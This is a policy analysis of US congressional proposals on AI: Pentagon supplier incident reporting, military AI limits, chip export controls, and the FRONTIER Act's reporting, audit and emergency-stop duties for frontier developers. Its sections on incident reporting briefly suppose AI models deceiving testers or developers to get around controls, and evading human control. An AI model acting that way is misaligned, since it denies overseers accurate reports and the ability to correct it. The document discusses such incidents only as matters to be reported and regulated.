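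That could still be useful, since the government would learn about a model's dangerous abilities before its release. But the reports would go to a department with its own interest in using those abilities. The recipients include Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations, but not automatically CAISI, the civilian office that tests AI models.

### How far to restrict military AI

Besides its reporting clause, Gillibrand's bill would restrict the Pentagon's own use of AI, which was the focus of Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The bill would ban the department from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them. It would also generally prohibit the use of AI to track Americans in the United States, map their associations or give them risk scores. The exceptions include cyber defence, specific threats to military personnel or sites,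 and cases where the person consents.

The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. For example, the military couldn't send out a drone to find and destroy enemy tanks on its own. It could still use homing missiles if a person has chosen the target, and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming weapons.

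For the riskiest uses that remained legal, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to approve deployment in writing. The department would first have to test the system under realistic conditions, complete a legal review, train operators, provide a way to switch the system off and identify the people accountable for its decisions. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each type of high-risk application. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could notify Congress up to 48 hours afterwards.

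The Senate committee approved a less strict approach. Its bill would put the existing review process into law, so a Secretary could no longer change it alone. Supporters of tighter limits could reply that a review leaves the decision with officials who may want the weapon. The committee's summary mentions "prohibited uses" without listing them, so it's hard to tell how much of Gillibrand's approach the committee adopted. The bill would also allow the Pentagon to set up a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the committee probably didn't want to ban most of them.

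In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the final bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Negotiators could partly meet that demand by keeping the Senate committee's provision. A broad ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to include, because it would limit what the military can buy, not just how it reviews new systems.

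### The insider threat bill

In September, Gillibrand joined Banks in introducing the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601. The bill's notification system grew out of her earlier proposal, according to a DefenseScoop report cited by The Vanguard USA (2026).

S. 5601 would cover a company that has or seeks defence contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI or services that use it. The bill would apply only if the company and its affiliates put at least $1 billion into AI research in the three years before the contract, or if the company uses a model from another company that did.

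These thresholds would fix some problems with older contractor rules. Because the statute would set them, the Secretary could not exclude every supplier by declining to designate their models. Counting affiliates' research spending would also make it harder for a developer to avoid the duty by selling through a small subsidiary. The second condition would cover companies that build military software on another developer's model, although such a company could report a theft from that developer only if the developer told it.

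The $100 million threshold could still exclude important suppliers, because a small contract can give the Pentagon access to a very capable model. The Vanguard USA noted that four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. If officials counted only the money they had spent, a company with one of these contracts might stay below the threshold for some time.

The Secretary would have 180 days to write regulations. Covered companies would then have to describe their policies on vetting staff, controlling access, securing their supply chains and preventing the theft of model weights. They would also have to report known or suspected security incidents involving their models, such as espionage or sabotage. Companies would submit this information with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days.

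Recertification would give the bill better enforcement than Gillibrand's clause. A company that falsely confirmed it had nothing to report might face a False Claims Act suit, which one of its own employees could file. Contractors will probably complain about the paperwork, because CMMC requires such a confirmation only once a year.

The company would have a separate deadline of 72 hours to notify the Defense Department of any information, incident or development that poses an "acute" risk to national security. The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the two Armed Services committees. This requirement might cover a model found to be capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, but only if the company considered the risk acute. Gillibrand's first bill names such capabilities explicitly.

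The joint bill is therefore narrower than S. 4656 on model behaviour and slower to take effect, but its coverage is more secure. The changes partly dilute S. 4656 and partly improve its drafting. The joint bill also has a Republican sponsor, which the reporting clause probably needed to have any chance in a Republican Congress.

Banks seems to have got an earlier version into the defence bill, or at least tried to. Before he introduced S. 5601, Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* described bipartisan legislation he had worked on "in the NDAA" that would require government AI contractors to report potential insider threats. The AI section of the Senate committee's summary doesn't mention such a requirement, but summaries leave out many provisions. If the committee's bill does contain it, negotiators could strengthen that text instead of adding a new proposal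 at the end of the year.

In the House, Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, drafted a much weaker amendment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Secretary issue voluntary guidance within 180 days on protecting AI from spies and disloyal employees. The Secretary would have to assess the risks within a year, update the guidance and report to Congress by July 2028.

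Jackson's amendment covers more companies than S. 5601 because it sets no minimum for contract value or research spending. But it states that it does not require contractors to adopt any of the recommended measures. Both proposals call for voluntary guidance, but only S. 5601 would require companies to report incidents. Negotiators who want a compromise that industry can easily accept could keep the guidance and drop the reporting requirement.

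Advice may still help a supplier that takes security seriously but doesn't know what the Pentagon wants. It would do less to fix the problem Banks described to DefenseScoop, that the Pentagon lacks "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". A company that discovers a spy on its staff has strong commercial reasons to keep quiet that advice wouldn't change.

The Senate bill also includes grants to help small businesses and companies new to defence work pay for CMMC's middle level of certification. The grants would do little for a large AI developer but could help smaller firms that build on its models.

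### If someone steals a model's weights

Suppose two large AI developers of the same size each discover that an intruder has copied the weights of their most capable model. One has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and the other does no government work.

| Proposal | Developer with the $200 million contract | Developer with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| House incident programme | No reporting duty unless the Pentagon adds one to the contract | No duty |
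| Senate committee's repository | No company duty stated in the summary | No duty |
| Jackson's amendment | No duty; it may follow the guidance if it wishes | No duty |
| Gillibrand's S. 4656 | Must report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering by Thursday morning, if the Secretary has designated the model it supplies | No duty |
| Banks and Gillibrand's S. 5601 | Must notify the Defense Department within 72 hours if the risk is acute; otherwise it reports the theft at its next certification, up to 90 days later | No duty, unless it is seeking enough Pentagon work to meet the threshold |

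Under either of the senators' bills, the Armed Services committees should hear about an urgent case within a week of the Pentagon receiving the report. S. 4656 is simpler for the company because it sets the same deadline for every theft of weights. Under S. 5601, the company would first have to decide whether the risk was acute. It clearly would be if a foreign government stole the company's best model, but theft by an unknown criminal might be harder to classify and require lengthy legal advice.

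None of the proposals would require the second developer to tell the Pentagon anything, even if its stolen model were the more dangerous of the two. Anthropic could end up in this position. The Vanguard USA noted that the Pentagon left it out of agreements with eight companies in May 2026, during a dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's Claude models. If Anthropic had no defence contracts and sought none, neither of the senators' bills would cover a theft of its weights.

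CIRCIA's final rule may eventually fill part of this gap by requiring both developers to report the theft to CISA. It would not require them to report that a model had deceived its testers. If both developers discovered such deception, the first would have seven days to report it under S. 4656 if the behaviour was serious enough, but the second would not have to report it under any of these texts.

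The House bill could reach the second developer indirectly. Defense Daily reported that the House added a renewal of the Defense Production Act through 2031. In 2023 President Biden used the act to order developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could try to issue a similar order if the act were still in force, though a court might doubt that a law about industrial supply lets the government require regular reports on AI safety.

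### Letting competitors cooperate

Another proposal for the bill would give AI companies a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Companies that warn each other about a dangerous model behaviour, or agree on how to respond, may worry that a regulator or a rival will treat this as collusion. The 2015 cyber information-sharing law covers only warnings about cyber threats, and a model that has learned to deceive its testers may not count as a cyber threat.

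An exemption could make voluntary cooperation easier, especially for developers the reporting bills don't cover, but it would not require anyone to share information. If loosely drafted, it might also let the largest companies divide up markets or agree on terms that keep smaller rivals out. Limiting it to safety and security information would reduce that risk, but agreements to delay a model's release would be harder to classify, because they could both make the public safer and protect the companies from competition.

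### What negotiators had still to settle

By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment in the defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. The reporting proposals concern the Pentagon and its suppliers, so the leaders of the Armed Services committees can mostly decide on them without the approval of another committee's chair.

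That helps S. 5601, as does its bipartisan support. The bill is only two months old, though, and leaders tend to prefer older proposals. As Eastland noted, the administration usually lobbies for its final changes while negotiators reconcile the two versions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made clear that he wants the military to adopt AI faster, and he may see reports every 90 days as an obstacle.

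An incident programme inside the Pentagon therefore seems likely to survive in some form, but a reporting duty on suppliers is much less certain. If the final act contains only Jackson's version, the Pentagon will have to publish advice by about the middle of 2027, but suppliers will not have to follow it.

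## Chip export controls: removed from one defence bill, cleared for the next

Some of the best-supported AI proposals for the FY2027 defence bill deal with chips. Three bills would restrict what companies can sell to China, and would apply to chipmakers with or without defence contracts. By 3 December 2026, the three bills had every approval they needed to enter the compromise text. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a milder chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, even though the Senate had passed it.

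AI developers train their models on specialised chips, and Nvidia is the leading designer. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the best chips to China, partly to keep them from the Chinese military. Exporters of restricted chips need a licence from the Commerce Department. The department's authority comes largely from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the same defence act as the Huawei ban.

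### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

Jim Banks, the Republican who later sponsored the insider threat bill, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate's FY2026 defence bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), a company that wanted to sell advanced chips in China would have had to:

1. tell American buyers the price, quantity and other terms of the planned sale
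2. give them at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on those terms
3. serve any American buyer who asked before the Chinese customer
4. certify in its licence application that it had done this, had no backlog of American orders for similar chips, did not foresee the sale causing one, and was not offering foreigners better terms

The Commerce Department would have had to refuse any application without the certification. Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese internet company. A start-up in Texas could have asked for 500 of them at the same price, and Nvidia would have had to fill that order first. If other American buyers were still waiting for similar chips, Nvidia could not have sold any to the Chinese company.

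Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia saw no evidence that American buyers were failing to get high-end chips on time. If that was true, the company should have been able to certify easily that it had no backlog, but it would still have had to advertise each Chinese deal and wait three weeks.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) made a fuller case against the bill. It argued that a Chinese buyer would offer less knowing that an American could take over the deal at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers could use the published terms to undercut American ones. It also objected that the Senate's version measured a backlog against "commercially standard" delivery times, which regulators could interpret much more strictly than a company did. The last objection seems the strongest, because a company can't safely certify something that nobody has defined,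 while the sponsors probably cared little about the price Nvidia could get in China. Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft, which both buy and design AI chips, are among its general donors.

### How the GAIN AI Act dropped out

The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October 2025 by 77 to 20. The GAIN AI Act was in the manager's package of amendments, which Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described as noncontroversial. Outside the Senate, the act faced opposition from the White House, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, had urged Republican senators in September to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets and had recently made deals over chip sales to China. Sacks also warned that export controls could help Huawei, which makes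 competing chips.

The House bill had no equivalent, so the act's inclusion depended on the final negotiations. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were pressing members of Congress to reject the act. On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept it out of the defence bill.

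Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump the same day. The meeting probably changed little, because the White House had been campaigning against the act since September. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* nevertheless links the meeting to the act's removal. It is harder to judge how much Nvidia's lobbying mattered. Banks later claimed that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him. But the White House had its own reasons to oppose the act, and Republican negotiators might well have given way to a Republican president without Nvidia's lobbying.

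Within weeks the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Senator Jim Banks's office nonetheless claimed a partial success, writing in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Commerce Department had put the core principles of the GAIN AI Act into its January 2026 rule on H200 sales. As the act's sponsor, Banks has an interest in saying this, and the department can change the rule without congressional approval.

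### What the three bills of 2026 would require

| Bill | Who has to act | Main requirement | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | The Commerce Department; chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD | No sales of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; individual licences for less advanced ones | Ban shortened from two years; limits on remote access added |
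| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department, which writes the rule; companies that send advanced chips abroad | A way to track the location or inventory of exported chips | No major softening reported |
| MATCH Act | US officials, who negotiate with allies; makers of chipmaking machines, including foreign ones | Tighter limits on selling and servicing the machines in China | Companies may service restricted machines with US permission |

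The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on who may use the chips or let unauthorized users reach them remotely. The supply condition comes from the GAIN AI Act, but the government would certify instead of the company. Nvidia would have less paperwork but could not win approval for a Blackwell sale by serving American customers first.

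As introduced, the House version of the bill would also require the department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president can veto a joint resolution, so this power would rarely stop a sale that the White House wanted. The notice period might matter more, because members could object publicly before the chips left the country.

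Reports differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Lau and colleagues described a revised version that would make it permanent, but Eastland, writing a few days later, reported that it would last at least 18 months. A permanent ban would bind later presidents, whereas Congress would need another vehicle to extend an 18-month ban past mid-2028.

The act would also restrict remote access, which lets a Chinese company rent a chip in, for example, a Malaysian data centre instead of importing one. The White House added provisions on this to the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that already requires licences when overseas data centres supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The department could withdraw that rule,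 but not a statute. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department general power to license remote access.

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smugglers, who might buy chips through a company in Singapore and move them to China. A chip's location can be checked by timing its response to a signal from a server in a known place, since a slow response may mean the chip is further away than its owner claims. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically possible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. That makes the technical objection much weaker. A smuggler could presumably switch off such software, but a chip that stopped responding would at least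 give investigators a reason to inspect the site.

Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking "or" inventory monitoring, which could allow a weaker system. If the Commerce Department accepted a company's periodic count of its stock, smugglers could have months to move chips before anyone noticed.

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first try to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. If that failed, the administration would have to apply American rules to foreign companies, such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

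An earlier draft would have barred companies like ASML from sending staff to maintain restricted machines already in China. These machines need regular maintenance, so a ban could have gradually shut down production lines that Chinese factories had already paid for. The cleared version allows this work with US government permission. Eastland calls this a small win for the equipment makers, but it could become a large one if an administration that wanted better relations with China approved nearly every request.

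The MATCH Act also weakens the main argument against controls. Huang and others say that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips. Huawei could benefit less from that market if Chinese factories couldn't buy the machines needed to make advanced chips in large numbers. But this depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and on China not learning to build the machines itself.

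### What changed between the two years

The 2026 bills had much stronger backing in the House than the GAIN AI Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January, the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8 in April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills. Members had introduced the House version of the GAIN AI Act only about six weeks before negotiators published the FY2026 compromise text, which left the committee little time to build support for it.

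By mid-July, more than three months before the scandal around Huang, the managers of the Senate's FY2027 defence bill had put all three bills into their amendment. *Tech* (2026), a press report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators, although much of the technology industry opposed the bills. But the GAIN AI Act had got further in the Senate before it failed, because the Senate had not voted on the chip bills when leaders cleared them. The defence bill that the House passed also contained nothing comparable.

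Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company says it follows the law.

The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to replace him in January, promised to work to keep the provisions in the defence bill. Senate majority leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

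Scott then opened a televised hearing with Huang, who said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also insisted Nvidia had followed the export rules. Blocking the chip bills that same morning would have been awkward for Scott.

The scandal therefore probably mattered most at the end, when Nvidia or the White House could still have got the bills removed by objecting privately, as happened in 2025. It also helped that the bills' texts were ready, as the cyber incident reporting text had been in 2022.

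The White House also changed its approach. In 2025 it asked Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act. In November 2026 it was adding text to the AI OVERWATCH Act and giving technical comments on the MATCH Act, though it had endorsed neither. The scandal may explain some of this change, but the content of the main bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, also helps explain it. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the bill would largely write that policy into law, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have obstructed sales that he wanted to allow.

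Nvidia may also have had less to lose. It had stopped selling H200 chips to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October. Finally, the Democrats' election victories gave Republican leaders a reason to pass their own version before January.

### Could Trump still stop them?

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. Both spoke on the morning of the hearing, and Scott's approval has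 probably raised the odds since.

West's claim is a little too strong, since Trump vetoed the FY2021 defence bill, but Congress overrode him and could do so again. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggested that the chip restrictions could attract a veto-proof majority. Trump has a better opportunity to intervene before the vote, as he did with the spending bill of December 2024. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the text of the defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

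### The argument for a defence bill without riders

Some opponents say chip rules don't belong in the defence bill at all. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) called for a bill without them, to avoid harming the chip industry. This objection is mostly to the chip rules themselves, so anyone who holds it would presumably oppose them in separate bills too.

A better argument, which doesn't depend on one's view of chip controls, is that members vote on the compromise text as a whole, so they never have to decide whether a particular rider is a good idea. The MATCH Act could start a serious dispute with the Netherlands and Japan, yet most members of Congress will not have debated it on the floor or had a say in details such as the change to the servicing rule.

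Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Congress to vote on each of the three bills separately for a different reason, to show how seriously it takes the issue. He told this to the Wall Street Journal in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Passing the bills separately would also prevent negotiators from quietly removing them, as they can with riders.

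In a letter to House leaders, the conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation argued for using the defence bill because advanced chips are central to AI, cyberwarfare and the modernization of the military. This is a good response to the objection that the chip bills are irrelevant to defence, and they are certainly more closely connected to it than a register of company owners is. But it doesn't address the complaint about scrutiny. Supporters can reply that a House committee approved all three bills by large margins, but the committee did not vote on the final wording.

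Separate votes would probably mean a long wait. The AI OVERWATCH Act cleared its House committee in January with only two votes against, yet in November its supporters still saw the defence bill as the way to pass it. Anyone who believes that chips are reaching the Chinese military now will find that delay unacceptable.

### Did the chip bills crowd out rules on AI models?

The chip bills took up a lot of attention while negotiators were settling the defence bill. Leaders also had to negotiate with the White House over them, and Steinhauser expected policy concessions. The administration might have asked for something in return for accepting limits on chip sales, such as dropping the proposed duty on AI suppliers to report incidents to the Pentagon. Banks sponsored both the reporting proposal and the AI OVERWATCH Act, and may have had to choose which to fight for.

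There is no public evidence that any of this happened, and negotiators are not known to have dropped any already cleared rule on AI models. The chip bills also needed approval from different committees than the supplier proposals, which fall mostly to Armed Services.

For general duties on frontier developers, a lack of agreement is the more convincing explanation. The FRONTIER Act was moving separately, and in November one of its two House sponsors was still rewriting it without the other's consent. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren making a similar distinction. She said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development, but that she had met no American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI.

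Congress can also agree more easily on chips because the new duties mostly extend an existing licensing system. The Commerce Department has controlled chip exports for years, so members don't have to create a regulator or decide what counts as dangerous behaviour by a model. The companies that would lose sales are rich and well connected, but so are AI developers, and Nvidia's influence was not enough once its chief executive was in trouble.

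The evidence does not show whether the chip bills reduced the chances of the supplier reporting duty, which negotiators may still include. The Pentagon's own incident programme would be a better test, because the House passed it as part of its defence bill. If negotiators dropped the programme without any objection from the Armed Services committees, crowding out by the chip bills would become a more plausible explanation.

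## The FRONTIER Act: mandatory duties on developers in a bill of their own

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would cover frontier developers whether or not they do business with the Pentagon, unlike the incident reporting proposals for the FY2027 defence bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues, two from each party. It would make developers of the largest AI models report serious incidents within 72 hours, and would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop using a dangerous model. By early December neither chamber had voted on it, and its two main sponsors no longer agreed on the text.

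### Three versions in six months

The bill began as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. They then split up the draft, and its rules for frontier developers became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a further revision. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

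| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, if they earn over $50 million a year | Any developer of such a model | No change reported |
| Heavier duties apply to | Those earning over $500 million a year | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending | No change reported |
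| Outside checks | A licensed verifier, every six months | A yearly audit; for the top tier, a licensed verifier as well | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Wider reporting |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | No change reported |
| State laws | Overrides laws on developing AI models | Overrides developers' duties on three subjects | Overrides only weaker state laws |
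| Sunset | Three years | None | None reported |

### Who would be covered

The July bill's lowest tier has no revenue test, so a university spin-off that trained one very large model and had no revenue would have to report incidents and publish a description of each new model's uses, limits and risk tests.

A developer enters the middle tier if, over three years, it and its affiliates earn more than $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It would include roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong. Because a company must meet both thresholds, a developer that spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were.

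*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill would let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. Better training methods let developers achieve the same ability with fewer calculations, so a dangerous model could in time fall below the thresholds. The bill tells officials to take such advances into account but doesn't let them lower the thresholds in response. Sponsors who worry about covering small companies could allow changes in both directions and require Congress to approve any reduction.

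### Safety frameworks and outside checks

Companies in the middle and top tiers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, protects the model's weights and responds to incidents. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that amount to a cyberattack or certain serious crimes, or by evading control.

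Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, so a fairly careless company could promise little and still pass a yearly audit of whether it kept its promises. The bill tries to prevent this by giving officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require companies in the top tier to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a government licence, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

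The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the government simultaneously at least every six months. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding it. The Foundation for American Innovation, the conservative think tank that also supports the chip bills, favours this design because it uses specialists' expertise and limits the government to licensing them and intervening in emergencies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. The July bill partly addressed these complaints by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest companies.

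Precautions count as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test to give an auditor, because a model that might speed up cancer research could pass with a risk that nobody would accept from a less useful one. Two honest verifiers could also reach opposite answers. Verifiers would be nearly immune from lawsuits, but they would lose their licences if models they approved turned out to be too dangerous.

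The start date is a more practical weakness. A top-tier company would have to hire a verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one able to do the work, but the bill sets no deadline for that licence. CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law, has the same flaw because its reporting duty starts only when an agency finishes a rule.

### What developers would have to report

The June draft listed three kinds of incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and any failure of its safeguards. The July bill kept the first two and replaced the third with actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also added a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

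The change to the third category narrows the duty considerably. Users routinely get past AI models' safeguards, and a duty to report every case would bury the government in trivial reports. But under the July wording, a company that found its model had given someone real help with a biological weapon might not have to report it until people were hurt. A better definition would cover a safeguard failure that exposed a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone had yet been harmed.

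The 72 hours start when a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. Every three months, companies in the two higher tiers would also have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could matter more than the incident reports, since developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it.

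Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a separate AI Incident Reporting Act with a seven-day deadline. Reports under both bills would go to the Commerce Department, so the bills differ mainly in speed. Seven days would give a company time to investigate puzzling behaviour by a model, but it is too long for stolen weights or a break-in still under way. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer correct a report later, so an incomplete first report would do little harm. Senator Gillibrand's bill for Pentagon suppliers uses both deadlines, with 72 hours for thefts and seven days for worrying behaviour, which seems better.

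### Penalties and who could enforce them

A developer that broke these rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas CIRCIA has no fine for failing to report. State attorneys general could also sue, so they could still enforce the law if a federal administration declined to, as the Treasury did with the Corporate Transparency Act.

A state attorney general must first opt in under regulations that the bill says federal officials "may" write. If officials write none, a developer could argue that no state has validly opted in. Deleting the reference to regulations would solve this.

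Middle- and top-tier companies would also have to register with the government every year. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. This threshold is stricter than the 25% in the Corporate Transparency Act, but it would apply to a handful of companies instead of millions.

The June draft gave most of the oversight work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and authorized $100 million a year for it. The July bill gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could use the centre's staff but wouldn't have to. The bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions and authorizes no money beyond a registration fee that covers the cost of the register. The new office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and open a channel for incident reports, though CISA, an established agency, has spent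 far longer on one rule.

### The power to stop a model

The largest addition in July was the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order can come first.
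2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days unless the Secretary issues a final one, with written reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison. Orders would also normally cover later models trained substantially on a restricted model's outputs, which would stop a developer from relaunching the same system under another name.

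A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A wrongly issued provisional order could therefore keep a product off the market for weeks, which is a serious drawback, and a Secretary could abuse the power to punish a company that had annoyed the White House. Still, if a model were already attacking other computers, a court ruling that took three months would be little use.

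The bill also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore get some protection from improvised orders under older laws, but they would face a regulator that could shut down their most valuable product.

### Preemption as the price of agreement

Obernolte and Trahan's bargain gave Democrats binding federal duties on developers and gave Republicans and the industry a single national rule. Each side had to accept something it disliked, because the White House had asked in March for limits on state AI laws but opposed a new federal regulator.

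The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office also said the draft would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, although its text did not distinguish this from preemption.

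Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn existing state rules into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, also criticized the draft, while two technology trade groups backed it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led an earlier AI task force with Obernolte.

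In July the sponsors narrowed the subjects on which the bill would preempt state law but removed the time limit on preemption. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, apply general laws to AI and regulate its users. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. California's law on training data would probably survive, because it isn't mainly about catastrophic risk.

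The summary describes this as matching preemption to the duties that the federal act would impose, but the match is poor for incident reporting. The federal duty covers only frontier models, while the preemption clause covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". A developer just below the threshold would not have to report incidents to the federal government, and no state could require it to report them either. States also could not require reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which is close to the category that the sponsors had removed from the federal list. On these points the July bill would take away state powers without replacing them, as the moratorium that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in 2025 would have done on a larger scale.

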